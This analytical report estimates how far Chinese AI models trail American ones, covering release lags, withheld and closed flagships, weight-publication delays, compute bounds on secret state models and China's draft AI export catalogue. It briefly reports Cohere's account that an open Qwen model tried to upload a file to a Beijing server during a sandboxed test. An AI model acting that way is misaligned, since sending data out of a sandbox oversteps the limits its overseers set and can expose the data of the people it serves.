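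The American lag in the formula is that of the American model that the Chinese one has matched, which is usually several months old. Kimi K3, with a preliminary ECI of 155.5, had roughly caught up with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released on 5 February. The public waited three and a half months for Mythos-level ability, but that lag, the newest and longest American one, counts only once a Chinese model reaches that level. Including it in K3's gap would exaggerate the correction.

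scaling01's forecast illustrates how much the starting date matters. It had Chinese models reaching Mythos Preview's score on 7 March 2027, eleven months after the partner programme began. Counting from first staff use gives 12.4 months, and counting from Fable 5's general release gives 8.9. The forecast is from July and takes no account of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the date may prove too late. But the spread of three and a half months would be the same whatever the date.

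If the American lag is as guessed above and the Chinese lag is about a month, the correction adds between zero and three months to the public gap.

### Models without a release date

The formula doesn't work for a model that its developer never releases, because outsiders can give only a minimum length for the lag. Leaving such models out biases any average, because the average then includes only the lags that have ended. An average of American lags calculated in May 2026 would have included the 12 days for Opus 4.6 but not Mythos Preview, which had already been in use for three months.

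Later releases sometimes let outsiders estimate how long a level of ability was kept internal. Once Fable 5 reached about the level of Mythos Preview, outsiders could work out how long that level had existed only inside Anthropic, which they couldn't have done in March. If the leader keeps building stronger models for internal use alone, estimates will always miss part of its lead.

When a withheld model has a score, outsiders can convert its lead in points into months, as with Model 2's 1.5 points. But the score nearly always comes from the developer, and it may not measure what the model was built to do. Epoch AI can't score most withheld models. For example, it lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, announced in May 2026, as unreleased and without an ECI. Epoch AI estimates the gap between open and closed models at four months, but notes as a limitation that leading closed developers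 "do not always release their most capable models", for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. It expects this to make the estimate too low, if anything.

### What developers must report

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must do this every three months unless they propose another reasonable schedule. They must also publish a general framework that explains how they manage these risks, but the summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

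These summaries concern risk, so the law doesn't require benchmark scores, parameter counts or completion dates. A state official may learn that a company considers an internal model dangerous without learning how many months ahead it is. SB 53 also applies only to models above its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which by Anthropic's account excludes most Claude models released in 2026 and could exclude capable internal models too. Anthropic's proposal to lower the threshold to 10²⁵ therefore matters more for unreleased models than for released ones, which outsiders can test.

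The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes how to meet them. A company that signs the code gives the European Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards by the time it puts the model on the European market. The Act also requires providers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the Act's compute threshold, which can happen during training. But these rules are mainly for models intended for the European market, and they may well not apply to a model that only a company's American staff use.

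The code may still affect release lags. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for evaluating most serious risks, according to miclchen. METR had access to GPT-5 for exactly 20 business days before launch, although its work took three weeks. The UK AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. If developers gave every outside tester the full 20 days before release, American lags would rarely be shorter than a month.

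Anthropic discloses more about its internal models than either set of rules requires, but late. It published its report on Model 2 about a month after the period the report covered. Its previous risk report, from February, discussed no model more capable than Opus 4.6, although staff began using Mythos Preview that month.

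## Closed Chinese flagships and delayed weights

Several of the best Chinese models are sold without published weights, so a survey of open-weight models leaves them out. Such a survey can also miss an open model for a week or two, because many Chinese developers start selling a new model before they publish its weights.

### Alibaba's reversals

For a long time Alibaba released the weights of its smaller models and kept its largest ones closed. In 2025 it published the weights of Qwen3-235B-A22B but offered Qwen3-Max, which has about a trillion parameters, only through its own services. DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that Alibaba had kept every "Max" model closed since the line began in January 2025.

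In spring 2026 Alibaba kept more of its models closed. It withheld the weights of Qwen3.6-Plus, Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and then Qwen3.7-Max, but published the less capable Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It also started charging for Qwen Code, its command-line programming tool. DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* notes that these changes followed turnover in the Qwen team's leadership, and interprets them as a sign that Alibaba wanted revenue more than reach. Alibaba disclosed as little about Qwen3.7-Max as American developers do about their flagships, withholding even the parameter count and architecture.

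In August Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the first Max model that outsiders could download. The public version handles only text and lacks the full million-token context window of the version Alibaba sells through its API, which also accepts images and video. Companies that earn more than $50 million a year from hosting the model, or from coding assistants built on it, need a separate licence. Alibaba had published neither a technical report nor a model card when *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* appeared.

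Qwen4-Max followed on 16 November, again without weights. This was a return to Alibaba's usual practice, since Qwen3.8-Max had been the only open Max model, although The Next Web's summary of Stan's article contrasts Qwen4-Max with "earlier Qwen flagships". Alibaba promised smaller open versions (Bloomberg, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*, 2026) and published the first in early December.

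Alibaba still disclosed more about Qwen4-Max than American companies usually do about a closed model. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the main network has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 71 billion are active. Another 328 billion parameters store the results of calculations the model often repeats. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, as it did Qwen3, pretraining took about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The token count is a guess, and outsiders can't check the active parameter count without the weights.

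### The other large developers

ByteDance has been the most consistent in keeping its flagship models closed. On 23 June it launched Seed 2.1 in its Doubao chatbot, coding tool TRAE and cloud API (杨, 2026, *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布*). According to headlines collected on DoNews' *字节Seed* page, the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly insists on proprietary models developed entirely in-house and rejects distillation, even though this has left ByteDance behind its competitors.

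Baidu opened older generations of Ernie but sells Ernie 5.0 as a closed model. Z.ai made GLM-5-Turbo a closed model in spring while still publishing its main GLM models. In April, Tencent offered its flagship Hunyuan models only through its cloud API, but on 28 August Tencent (2026) released a preview of Hy4, with 770 billion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and opened it the same day. Tencent (2026) launched the finished Hy4 on 4 November and published its weights later that month.

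Since October, then, Moonshot and Tencent have opened their new flagships while Alibaba has kept its own closed.

### Money, and why the summer went the other way

In April, ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributed the turn to closed models to Chinese developers' need to make money. The newsletter put Gulf investment in MiniMax and Z.ai at about $100 million, compared with about $15 billion in Anthropic and OpenAI, and doubted that the Chinese state would pay for open models. It expected some companies to keep publishing models slightly behind the Chinese frontier. It argued that even a brilliant DeepSeek V4 wouldn't change the business reality for other developers.

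Within four months, Moonshot had released the weights of Kimi K3, then the strongest Chinese model on several tests, and Alibaba had released those of Qwen3.8-Max, though the need for money can't have disappeared between April and August.

Competition explains the change better. In August Kimi K3 scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index and Qwen3.7-Max scored 47. Alibaba's closed flagship was no longer the best Chinese model, so keeping it closed protected less revenue than it had in May. Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max at a conference in Shanghai days after K3 became available. The licence and the limits on the public version also let Alibaba keep earning from the model. But President Xi publicly supported open source in July too, so the dates alone can't separate the effect of commercial pressure from that of political encouragement.

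In the state-run Global Times article *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026), the telecom analyst Ma Jihua gave a different explanation, saying that chip restrictions had pushed Chinese companies towards efficient, open models and away from closed systems that need enormous computing power. That may be true over several years, but the restrictions were already in force when Alibaba and Z.ai closed some of their models in spring.

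The competition account explains Qwen4-Max less well. Alibaba kept the model closed even though Moonshot had just published one that beat it on the Artificial Analysis index. The price also doesn't suggest that Alibaba expected a large premium. Alibaba charges $4.50 per million output tokens, less than half the $10 that Willison listed for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba runs a large cloud business and may have wanted to be the only company hosting the model, even at a low price.

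Safety may also have played a part. In October the AI company Cohere said that an open Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test. Stan recounts that Alibaba then removed data that would have improved Qwen4-Max's attack skills and added safety training. But according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Moonshot had also cut hacking data from K3.1 Pro, and it still published the weights. A developer worried about hacking evidently has options besides keeping a model closed.

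### Were the closed models stronger?

Mostly they weren't. The table compares closed Chinese models with open ones from about the same time. The ranges are Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

| Index and date | Closed model | Score | Open model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, summer 2025 | Qwen3-Max | 144.9 (139.8–159.4) | Qwen3-235B-A22B | 145.8 (142.3–153.0) |
| ECI, April 2026 | Qwen 3.6 Max Preview | 150.2 (147.0–159.1) | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 (148.4–159.3) |
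| Artificial Analysis, November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | 43 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 |

The comparison in the first row slightly favors the open model, because Epoch AI tested its "Thinking" version, which reasons at length before it answers, but tested the ordinary version of the closed Qwen3-Max.

The April comparison is the cleanest because both models have the same release date, 20 April. Their intervals overlap almost completely. If the errors were independent, Qwen 3.6 Max could have been anywhere from about 10 points behind Kimi to 8 points ahead. A lead of 8 points equals five to seven months of progress at the American pace.

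The errors are probably not independent, though. For most recent models, the interval reaches about 3 points below the score and 6 to 9 points above it, whoever made the model. This suggests a shared error that shifts the top of the scale and would largely cancel out in a comparison of two models. With only the 3-point errors counted, the closed model's lead was at most about 3 points, or a little over two months.

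TecStudio's *Qwen4-Max fica 3 pontos atrás do Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Qwen4-Max scored three points below Kimi K3.1 Pro on the index in November. Alibaba's own charts were also mixed. Qwen4-Max narrowly beat Claude Opus 5.5 on the programming test DeepSWE, 75.7 to 74.2, but scored 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2. Without a margin of error, the three-point gap on the index doesn't prove that Kimi is better, but it makes it unlikely that Alibaba is selling a closed model far ahead of the best open one.

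There are two exceptions. In May, Qwen3.7-Max scored 56.6 on the Artificial Analysis index, the highest of any Chinese model and just behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 57.2. (Its later score of 47 comes from a revised version of the index.) It used about 97 million output tokens on the tests, against an average of 35 million, so long answers may explain some of its lead. A month earlier, no comparable lead had appeared on the general ECI-style scale, but that was for a different model.

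The other exception came in March 2026, when a closed ByteDance model led the Chinese entries on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), which ranks models by users' votes. Those votes reflect taste as well as ability. The order had changed by August, when IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's rankings, listed Qwen3.8-Max at 1497 points and Kimi K3 at 1485, ahead of the closed Qwen3.7-Max preview at 1475. These differences are small. On Arena's scale, users should prefer a model with a 10-point lead about 51.4% of the time, and one with a 22-point lead about 53% of the time. The top-ranked model, Claude Fable 5, had a margin of error of 6 points, and newer models with fewer votes usually have wider margins.

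In late November, the three highest-ranked Chinese models on Arena's general list were all open. IT之家 reported Arena scores of 1488 for Kimi K3, 1484 for Qwen3.8-Max and 1482 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. K3.1 Pro ranked below its predecessor despite strong test results, which is a good reason not to read too much into small differences on Arena. Qwen4-Max entered the separate list for agents in 18th place, but scores on the two lists aren't comparable.

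### From launch to published weights

| Model (2026) | On sale | Weights published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24 April | 24 April | None |
| GLM-5.2 | 13 June | 16 June | 3 days |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 27 July | 11 days |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 3 August | Within about a week | Up to 7 days |
| Hy4 preview | 28 August | 28 August | None |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 10 September | 10 September | None |
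| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October | By 5 November | Up to 13 days |
| Hy4 | 4 November | 20 November | 16 days |
| Hy4 flash | 16 November | 18 November | 2 days |
| Qwen4-Max | 16 November | Not by 5 December | At least 19 days |
| MiniMax M4 | 3 December | Promised | Some weeks, as planned |

The Hy4 dates come from TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026) and *Tencent releases Hy4 flash model weights for local deployment* (2026). Among the nine models whose weights have been released, the median delay was three days and the longest was 16. Like the figures for American release lags, these exclude models whose weights are still unreleased, such as Qwen4-Max, whose weights may never be released.

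The spring delays are harder to date. AI Productivity's *Chinese AI Labs Are All Withholding Open-Source Models at the Same Time* (2026) listed six model names whose weights were missing in early April, including MiniMax M2.7, GLM-5.1, GLM-5-Turbo and Qwen3.6. It suggested that the developers' similar explanations might point to guidance from regulators or even coordination, but it quoted none of the explanations and gave no launch dates. The later releases don't look like the result of a joint policy. Z.ai soon published GLM-5.1, which Epoch AI dates to 7 April, while Alibaba released the weights of the smaller Qwen3.6 models but never the largest. ChinaTalk had already described GLM-5-Turbo as closed, so its missing weights were probably not just a delay.

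Even a short delay in publishing weights can change a ranking considerably. On 27 October, four days after Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 46 points on a new version of its index. The best models with published weights, GLM-5.3 and an October update of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, scored 32, and Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. The gap between open and closed models was therefore 12 points if K3.1 Pro counted as open immediately and 26 if it counted only once its weights were published. The two counts agreed again about nine days later.

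Artificial Analysis counted K3.1 Pro as open but marked its weights as unreleased, which is a sensible compromise. Maier (2026), by contrast, argues in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that "open-weight" describes only an intention until the weights arrive, and that outsiders can't check the developer's numbers before then. Maier is right about the intention but exaggerates how little outsiders could check, since Artificial Analysis tested K3.1 Pro without the weights. Outsiders still couldn't check its size and design, or whether the weights would match the model they had been testing.

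The API version of Qwen3.8-Max scored 1,301 on Arena's ranking for images, second only to Claude Fable 5. The public weights can't process images, so a survey that counts API scores as open-model scores can overstate the capabilities of the models people can download.

### From training to launch

The Chinese release lag *c* ends at launch, so it includes none of these delays. There is little public evidence on that lag, and most of it is indirect.

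Alibaba showed Qwen3.8-Max in the second half of July and began selling it at the start of August, so the model was working at least a few days, and perhaps two weeks, before launch. It opened a limited preview of Qwen4-Max five days before general release. DeepSeek's staff were using V4-Pro for coding before the V4 report came out. Both companies must have had working models before these dates, but there is no public information on how much earlier.

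Moonshot built Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving K3 further post-training, and launched it 99 days after K3. If the post-training began when K3 launched and took two months, at most about five and a half weeks remained for final tests and internal use. Moonshot could have started earlier, though, since it had the underlying model before K3's launch.

Alibaba also releases flagships so often that it probably doesn't hold finished ones back for long. It launched Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max three and a half months apart, and the two Max models before them came out in April and May. To hold each one back for half a year, it would have needed several finished flagships waiting at once. TechNode's *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model* (2026) reports that chief executive Eddie Wu told investors the company was already training its next Qwen model by 20 November, on chips from its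 subsidiary T-Head. Because that model was still in training, Wu's statement shows only that Alibaba began it before or soon after launching the previous one. A release lag of about a month remains a reasonable guess for Chinese developers.

### How much a count of open weights misses

The error in months is the time between the first Chinese model on sale at a given level of ability and the first with published weights at that level. In the table above, this error was at most 16 days for models whose weights were published after a delay, even when the difference in points was large.

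Among closed flagships, Qwen3.7-Max left surveys of open weights furthest behind on a capability index. Alibaba launched it in May, and Moonshot published the weights of the clearly stronger Kimi K3 on 27 July. A survey of open weights was therefore less than three months behind China's public frontier, and the lag was even shorter if another open model caught up in June. In the April comparison on Epoch's index, the lag could similarly be a little over two months, but it is most likely zero.

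Arena gives a looser limit on the delay. The closed ByteDance model led the Chinese entries in March, and open models had overtaken it by early August at the latest, so the delay was at most five months. It was probably shorter, and the differences in users' preferences were small.

Estimates that count only open-weight models usually place China's public frontier about right. Raschka's December estimate, which put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed leaders, leaves out Qwen4-Max, but Qwen4-Max scores lower than Kimi, so including it would hardly have changed the result. Leaving out closed models would matter more if Alibaba's next closed flagship overtook the best open model, or if DeepSeek used its new risk policy to sell a model without releasing the weights.

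## Whether stronger Chinese models exist that no one outside has seen

Anyone can buy access to a closed Chinese flagship and test it, but learning anything about a model that its developer has never sold or announced is much harder. China might have three kinds of such models: unfinished ones, finished ones that a company has decided to keep to itself, and ones that the state or the military has built in secret. The table lists the signs that each kind would probably leave.

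| Hypothesis | What outsiders would expect to see | What they have seen |
|---|---|---|
| Work in progress | A better flagship every few months | This pattern, and statements about models in training |
| A company's withheld tier | Leaks, partner programmes, talkative former staff, results that no released model could produce | Closed models on sale, but no good public evidence of a much stronger one |
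| A secret state or military model | Researchers who stop publishing, unexplained data centres, odd procurement, or possibly nothing | Talks about restricting access, reported travel limits, military interest in public models |

### Work in progress and DeepSeek's specialists

Chinese labs certainly have unreleased models in development. DeepSeek has told customers to expect a larger V4.1-Pro, and Alibaba was training its next Qwen model within days of launching Qwen4-Max. DeepSeek's V4 report also describes more than ten specialist models that the company used to make V4 and did not publish. These are probably not a hidden tier of stronger models, although they are an obvious candidate.

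DeepSeek made each specialist by giving a pretrained model further training in one field, and then trained a single student model to match the relevant specialist's next-token probabilities. The usual measure of mismatch in this kind of training is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

*D* = Σ *p*(*x*) · ln[ *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*) ]

where *p*(*x*) is the student's probability for token *x* and *q*(*x*) is the specialist's. Suppose the specialist gives three possible tokens 60%, 30% and 10%, and the student gives them 40%, 40% and 20%. *D* is then 0.09. If training moves the student to 55%, 33% and 12%, *D* falls to about 0.005, and it would reach zero if the two matched exactly.

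The student therefore learns to imitate a different teacher in each field. It will probably be slightly worse than each teacher in that teacher's own field, because one set of weights has to cover every field. But the teachers may be much worse outside their fields. The scores below are made up.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Writing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics specialist | 90 | 60 | 60 | 70 |
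| Coding specialist | 60 | 90 | 60 | 70 |
| Writing specialist | 60 | 60 | 90 | 70 |
| Merged model | 86 | 86 | 86 | 86 |

Each specialist in this example beats the merged model at its specialty but scores far below it overall. DeepSeek could score 90 in every area by sending each question to the right specialist, but it would have to keep many very large models running to gain four points. DeepSeek also published V4's base models, the versions before post-training, according to Hugging Face's article on V4. An outsider with enough chips and good training data could therefore make similar specialists.

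DeepSeek's staff survey is weak evidence that the company did not have a better general model in April. The 85 respondents were using V4-Pro for their own coding, and they would presumably have used a clearly stronger in-house model if allowed. A small team could still have been testing a model that most of the staff never saw.

### Whether a company would hold back a finished model

Holding back a finished flagship model hurts a Chinese developer commercially because competitors soon release their own. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, Alibaba began selling Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August. If Moonshot had held K3 back for a month, it would have lost much of the attention to the other two companies. Anthropic could restrict Mythos Preview because it was earning plenty from models that customers already considered among the best.

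Z.ai had an unusually good reason to hold back GLM-5.3. According to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), the company said that the model's hacking skills had advanced faster than expected during post-training. On ExploitBench, Anthropic recorded complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts by GLM-5.3 (12.2%) and 56 of 410 by Mythos Preview (13.7%). The difference would have a standard error of about 2.3 points even if every attempt were independent, so this test doesn't show that either model is better.

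Z.ai nevertheless published the weights two weeks after releasing the model. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview over the same kind of ability, so Z.ai's decision is the best single piece of evidence against the idea that Chinese labs generally withhold dangerous models. It is weaker evidence about how they would handle a model well ahead of the American frontier, because GLM-5.3 was about four months behind that frontier on CAISI's combined hacking tests.

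The chip shortage could make a stronger unreleased model either less or more likely. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes limited access to leading chips for training, serving users and safety evaluation. A company short of chips can hardly spare thousands of them for a model that earns nothing. But if it did train a very large model, it might be unable to serve it to the public, and might keep it to generate training data instead. Such a lack of serving capacity is realistic, since Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers after launching K3.

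A much stronger model would also be hard for a company to keep secret. News of Mythos Preview leaked 30 days after Anthropic gave it to staff. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes China's leading AI researchers as a small, tightly knit circle, and some of them change employers. After the turnover in the Qwen team's leadership this spring, several people outside Alibaba presumably knew what it had been building. None is known to have described a much stronger model that Alibaba had withheld.

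A small advantage would be easier to miss. The public knows about Anthropic's Model 2, which was slightly better than Mythos 5, because Anthropic described it in a risk report. Chinese developers don't usually publish such reports, so one of them could easily have an exploratory model that is a month or two ahead of its products.

### The argument over a state programme

In July 2026, four ChinaTalk contributors estimated how China would respond once one of its companies built a model at the level of Claude Mythos. They considered release with little interference, early access for ministries and selected companies, and a "black box" in which the state kept the full model and the public got a weakened version.

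| Contributor | Release with little interference | Selected users first | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene | 30% | 25% | 45% |

These are forecasts about a future model, not estimates of the probability that China already has a secret one. Irene, who gave the black box 45%, pointed to China's history of secret strategic projects. The government kept its nuclear, missile and satellite programme highly classified in its early years, and some researchers couldn't talk about their work until decades later. Under Mao it also built industrial cities in remote regions to hide them from American and Soviet observers. A model should be easier to hide than a factory, especially when hundreds of data centres are doing similar work.

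Jordan thought the earlier crackdown on technology companies had taught Xi Jinping that the state can't be relied on to produce such breakthroughs itself. Lily similarly said officials might doubt that the state could improve on what private companies had already built. Aqib noted that Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 without any visible state intervention. Even Irene thought staffing would be difficult, because China has few star researchers and many of them have lived abroad, which might make the security services wary. She therefore imagined the government partly absorbing an existing company.

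GLM-5.3 was a partial test of these forecasts, and the result favours Aqib's. Within weeks, a Chinese model with public weights had come close to Mythos Preview on exploit tests. But officials may not have realised in time how good it was. Aqib observed that the government didn't seem to monitor new models for hacking or biological abilities.

Chinese officials have considered restrictions. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks from June, led by the commerce ministry, with options ranging from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the talks involved Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai and also covered unreleased models. This doesn't show that those models were especially strong, since every developer has unreleased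 models. A model available only in China also wouldn't be secret, because Chinese customers could test it and foreigners would soon hear the results.

Reports about individual companies are ambiguous too. In March 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek had restricted some employees' foreign travel and that its parent company was holding their passports. These measures would make sense if the employees were doing secret state work, but also if DeepSeek feared losing trade secrets or staff. DeepSeek later published V4's weights and much of its design.

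Reuters reported in June 2025 that a senior US official had accused DeepSeek of aiding China's military and intelligence services. Reuters later described Chinese military tenders that mentioned DeepSeek's models. Military buyers who ask for a public model probably don't have a much better private one. But an intelligence unit with a better model might not share it with an office that buys software by tender.

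The most plausible secret model is probably a modified public one. The state could take Kimi K3's weights and train them further on hacking tasks. K3's pretraining took roughly 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, by the earlier estimate. If the further training took a fifth as much compute, or 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about 1,200 H100-class chips could do it in 90 days. The result might be much better than any public Chinese model at breaking into networks and no better at mathematics or office work. Such a model would matter a great deal for security but would hardly change an estimate of how far China trails in general ability.

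### How many chips a secret model would need

A secret general model built from scratch would need far more. Take a run of 10²⁶ operations, and suppose that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about what an H100 manages at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic. Over 90 days, the number of chips is

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 32,000

The number changes a lot with the type of chip.

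| Chip | Useful operations per second | Chips needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300, at four times V3's speed | 13.6 × 10¹⁴ | 9,500 |
| Nvidia H100, at 40% utilisation | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 32,000 |
| Nvidia H800, at the speed DeepSeek reached for V3 | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H20, at 40% utilisation | 0.6 × 10¹⁴ | 217,000 |

According to Asia Society, Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD links up to 8,192 of its Ascend 950 chips. Huawei advertises about 10¹⁵ operations a second for each chip in 8-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, four SuperPoDs, with nearly 33,000 chips in total, could just about finish the run in 90 days. Linking that many new chips reliably would be difficult, and lower utilisation would lengthen the run.

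China as a whole almost certainly has enough chips. In 2024 SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to deliver more than a million H20s there in a single year, nearly five times the number in the table. In January 2025 it estimated that DeepSeek alone had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including about 30,000 H20s. At the speeds above, DeepSeek could have completed the run in roughly four months if it had used them for nothing else. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the US export control bureau, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, and 32,000 would be only about a sixth of that.

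These estimates are old, and China's stock has presumably grown since. More recent estimates may not be much better. ChinaTalk, where two staff members have researched the subject, wrote in July that nobody has a high-confidence estimate of China's AI compute. Satellites can show a data centre but not which chips are inside or how heavily they are used. Chinese companies also use chips in other countries, and smuggled chips don't appear in sales records.

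The compute bound is therefore strongest as evidence against extreme claims. A run of 10²⁷ operations would take about 320,000 H100s for 90 days, or a million H20s for more than six months. Somebody would probably notice a secret project of that size, because it would take so many chips away from companies. A run of 10²⁶ operations would be easier to hide, and a competitive model may need even less. According to Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations. With 10,000 H100-class chips, a secret laboratory could do 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, more than the rough estimate for K3.

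A secret laboratory would need chips for experiments as well as for the final training run, and the experiments usually take much more compute. But Chinese developers have published so many designs and training methods that it could skip some of these experiments and spend less, although this openness also makes a secret programme less necessary.

### The draft export catalogue

China may be creating a legal basis for keeping some models at home. On 16 October 2026, the commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry published Announcement No. 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The others concern biomedicine and solar power. The draft would prohibit the export of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict the other 26, which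 exporters would need a licence to sell abroad.

The announcement itself contains no threshold for size or compute, and leaves the technical scope to an annex. The magazine 南风窗 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, reported the annex's criteria for restricting the core technology of a large model. Any one of them is enough:

- training compute of at least 10²⁶ operations
- at least 2 trillion parameters
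- a place among the world's ten most capable models

财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also reported the limit of 2 trillion parameters. That limit will matter sooner than the compute threshold. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, but its pretraining probably took about a fifth of 10²⁶ operations. 南风窗 noted that Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's Ernie 5.0 are also above 2 trillion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is below the limit, at 1.6 trillion, but met the ranking criterion. Companies might find that criterion hard to plan around, because a model could drop out of the top ten when competitors release better ones.

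Most of these models would face no real restriction, because the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. The ministry promises automatic licences, approved more or less on filing, for future open-source releases of restricted technology, according to 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Companies could still offer restricted models abroad through APIs, websites and apps. They would need a licence to install such a model on servers overseas, though the ministry says it may grant one automatically if the servers belong to the company's own cloud.

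Alibaba could therefore keep selling access to Qwen4-Max abroad without publishing its weights, although the model's main network has 2.4 trillion parameters. The draft does not require companies to publish the weights of such models or prevent foreigners from testing them.

Temporary registration began on the day of the announcement and lasts until the final catalogue takes effect. Before exporting a listed technology, a company must tell the ministry who will receive it, in which country, for what purpose and at roughly what price. This applies to selling or licensing the technology abroad and to passing control of its owner to a foreigner, which would cover a deal like Meta's purchase of Manus. It also applies to exports already under way. Companies must judge for themselves whether a technology is on the list.

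Registration has not visibly stopped open releases. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported that, on 22 October, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 5 November, even though the model is built on K3 and so exceeds the limit of 2 trillion parameters. Tencent published the weights of Hy4 later that month. Public comments on the draft closed on 15 November, and the draft was apparently still not final in early December.

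The catalogue's prohibited categories could still create a tier of withheld models. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists the core technology of models trained on the country's most sensitive data, and agents that serve critical infrastructure, national defence or core government work. The law would require such government models to stay in China. But most would probably be adapted to official tasks, and their existence wouldn't imply that they were better than Kimi at everything else.

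The rules on hacking may affect ordinary flagship models more. The draft would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating and altering malicious code, and restrict AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. It is unclear how officials would treat a general-purpose model that does both well. If they prohibited its export, automatic licensing for open-source releases might not help, and the developer would have to publish a weakened version and withhold the original. EconoTimes notes that the draft doesn't name GLM-5.3, whose release would be the obvious precedent.

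Officials could also change the policy with little public notice. An automatic licence gives the ministry a record of each planned release, and the ministry could later replace automatic approval with a real review. Developers already talk to regulators informally, so a company might cancel a release after a private conversation. The first sign would then probably be a longer delay before a developer published its weights, or a public version noticeably weaker than the one it sold.

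### How much the silence should count

No reliable public evidence shows that China has a secret model well ahead of its released ones. How far this should lower the probability depends on how soon such a model would have leaked. Suppose that someone initially gives it a probability *p*, and that an existing secret has a constant chance *k* of leaking each month. After *m* months without a leak, ignoring false reports, the probability becomes

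*p*(1 − *k*)ᵐ / [ *p*(1 − *k*)ᵐ + 1 − *p* ]

The table starts from 20% in both cases. The monthly chance of a leak is 10% for a company and 1% for a well-guarded state programme. All three numbers are invented.

| Secret | After 3 silent months | After 12 | After 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's withheld tier | 15% | 7% | 2% |
| State programme | 20% | 18% | 16% |

A year of silence cuts the probability that the company is hiding a stronger model by about two thirds, but barely changes the probability that the state is hiding one. The calculation covers only models that have been secret for the whole year. Three weeks of silence would be no reason to doubt that a company had finished a much stronger model in November 2026.

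The initial probability for a state programme therefore matters more than the silence, and it should depend on what the programme is supposed to have built. A secret hacking model based on public weights is quite likely, because it would be cheap and useful to the security services. A secret general model clearly ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro would need many more chips and scarce researchers, and the state would forgo the benefits of selling it. An initial probability of 5% to 10% seems reasonable for such a general model, though this is a judgement.

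Even the higher figure has little effect on the estimated gap between the two countries. A 10% chance of a hidden Chinese model three months ahead of the best public one shrinks the expected gap by 0.3 months, or about nine days. A one-month error in either country's release lag would change the estimate by more than three times as much.
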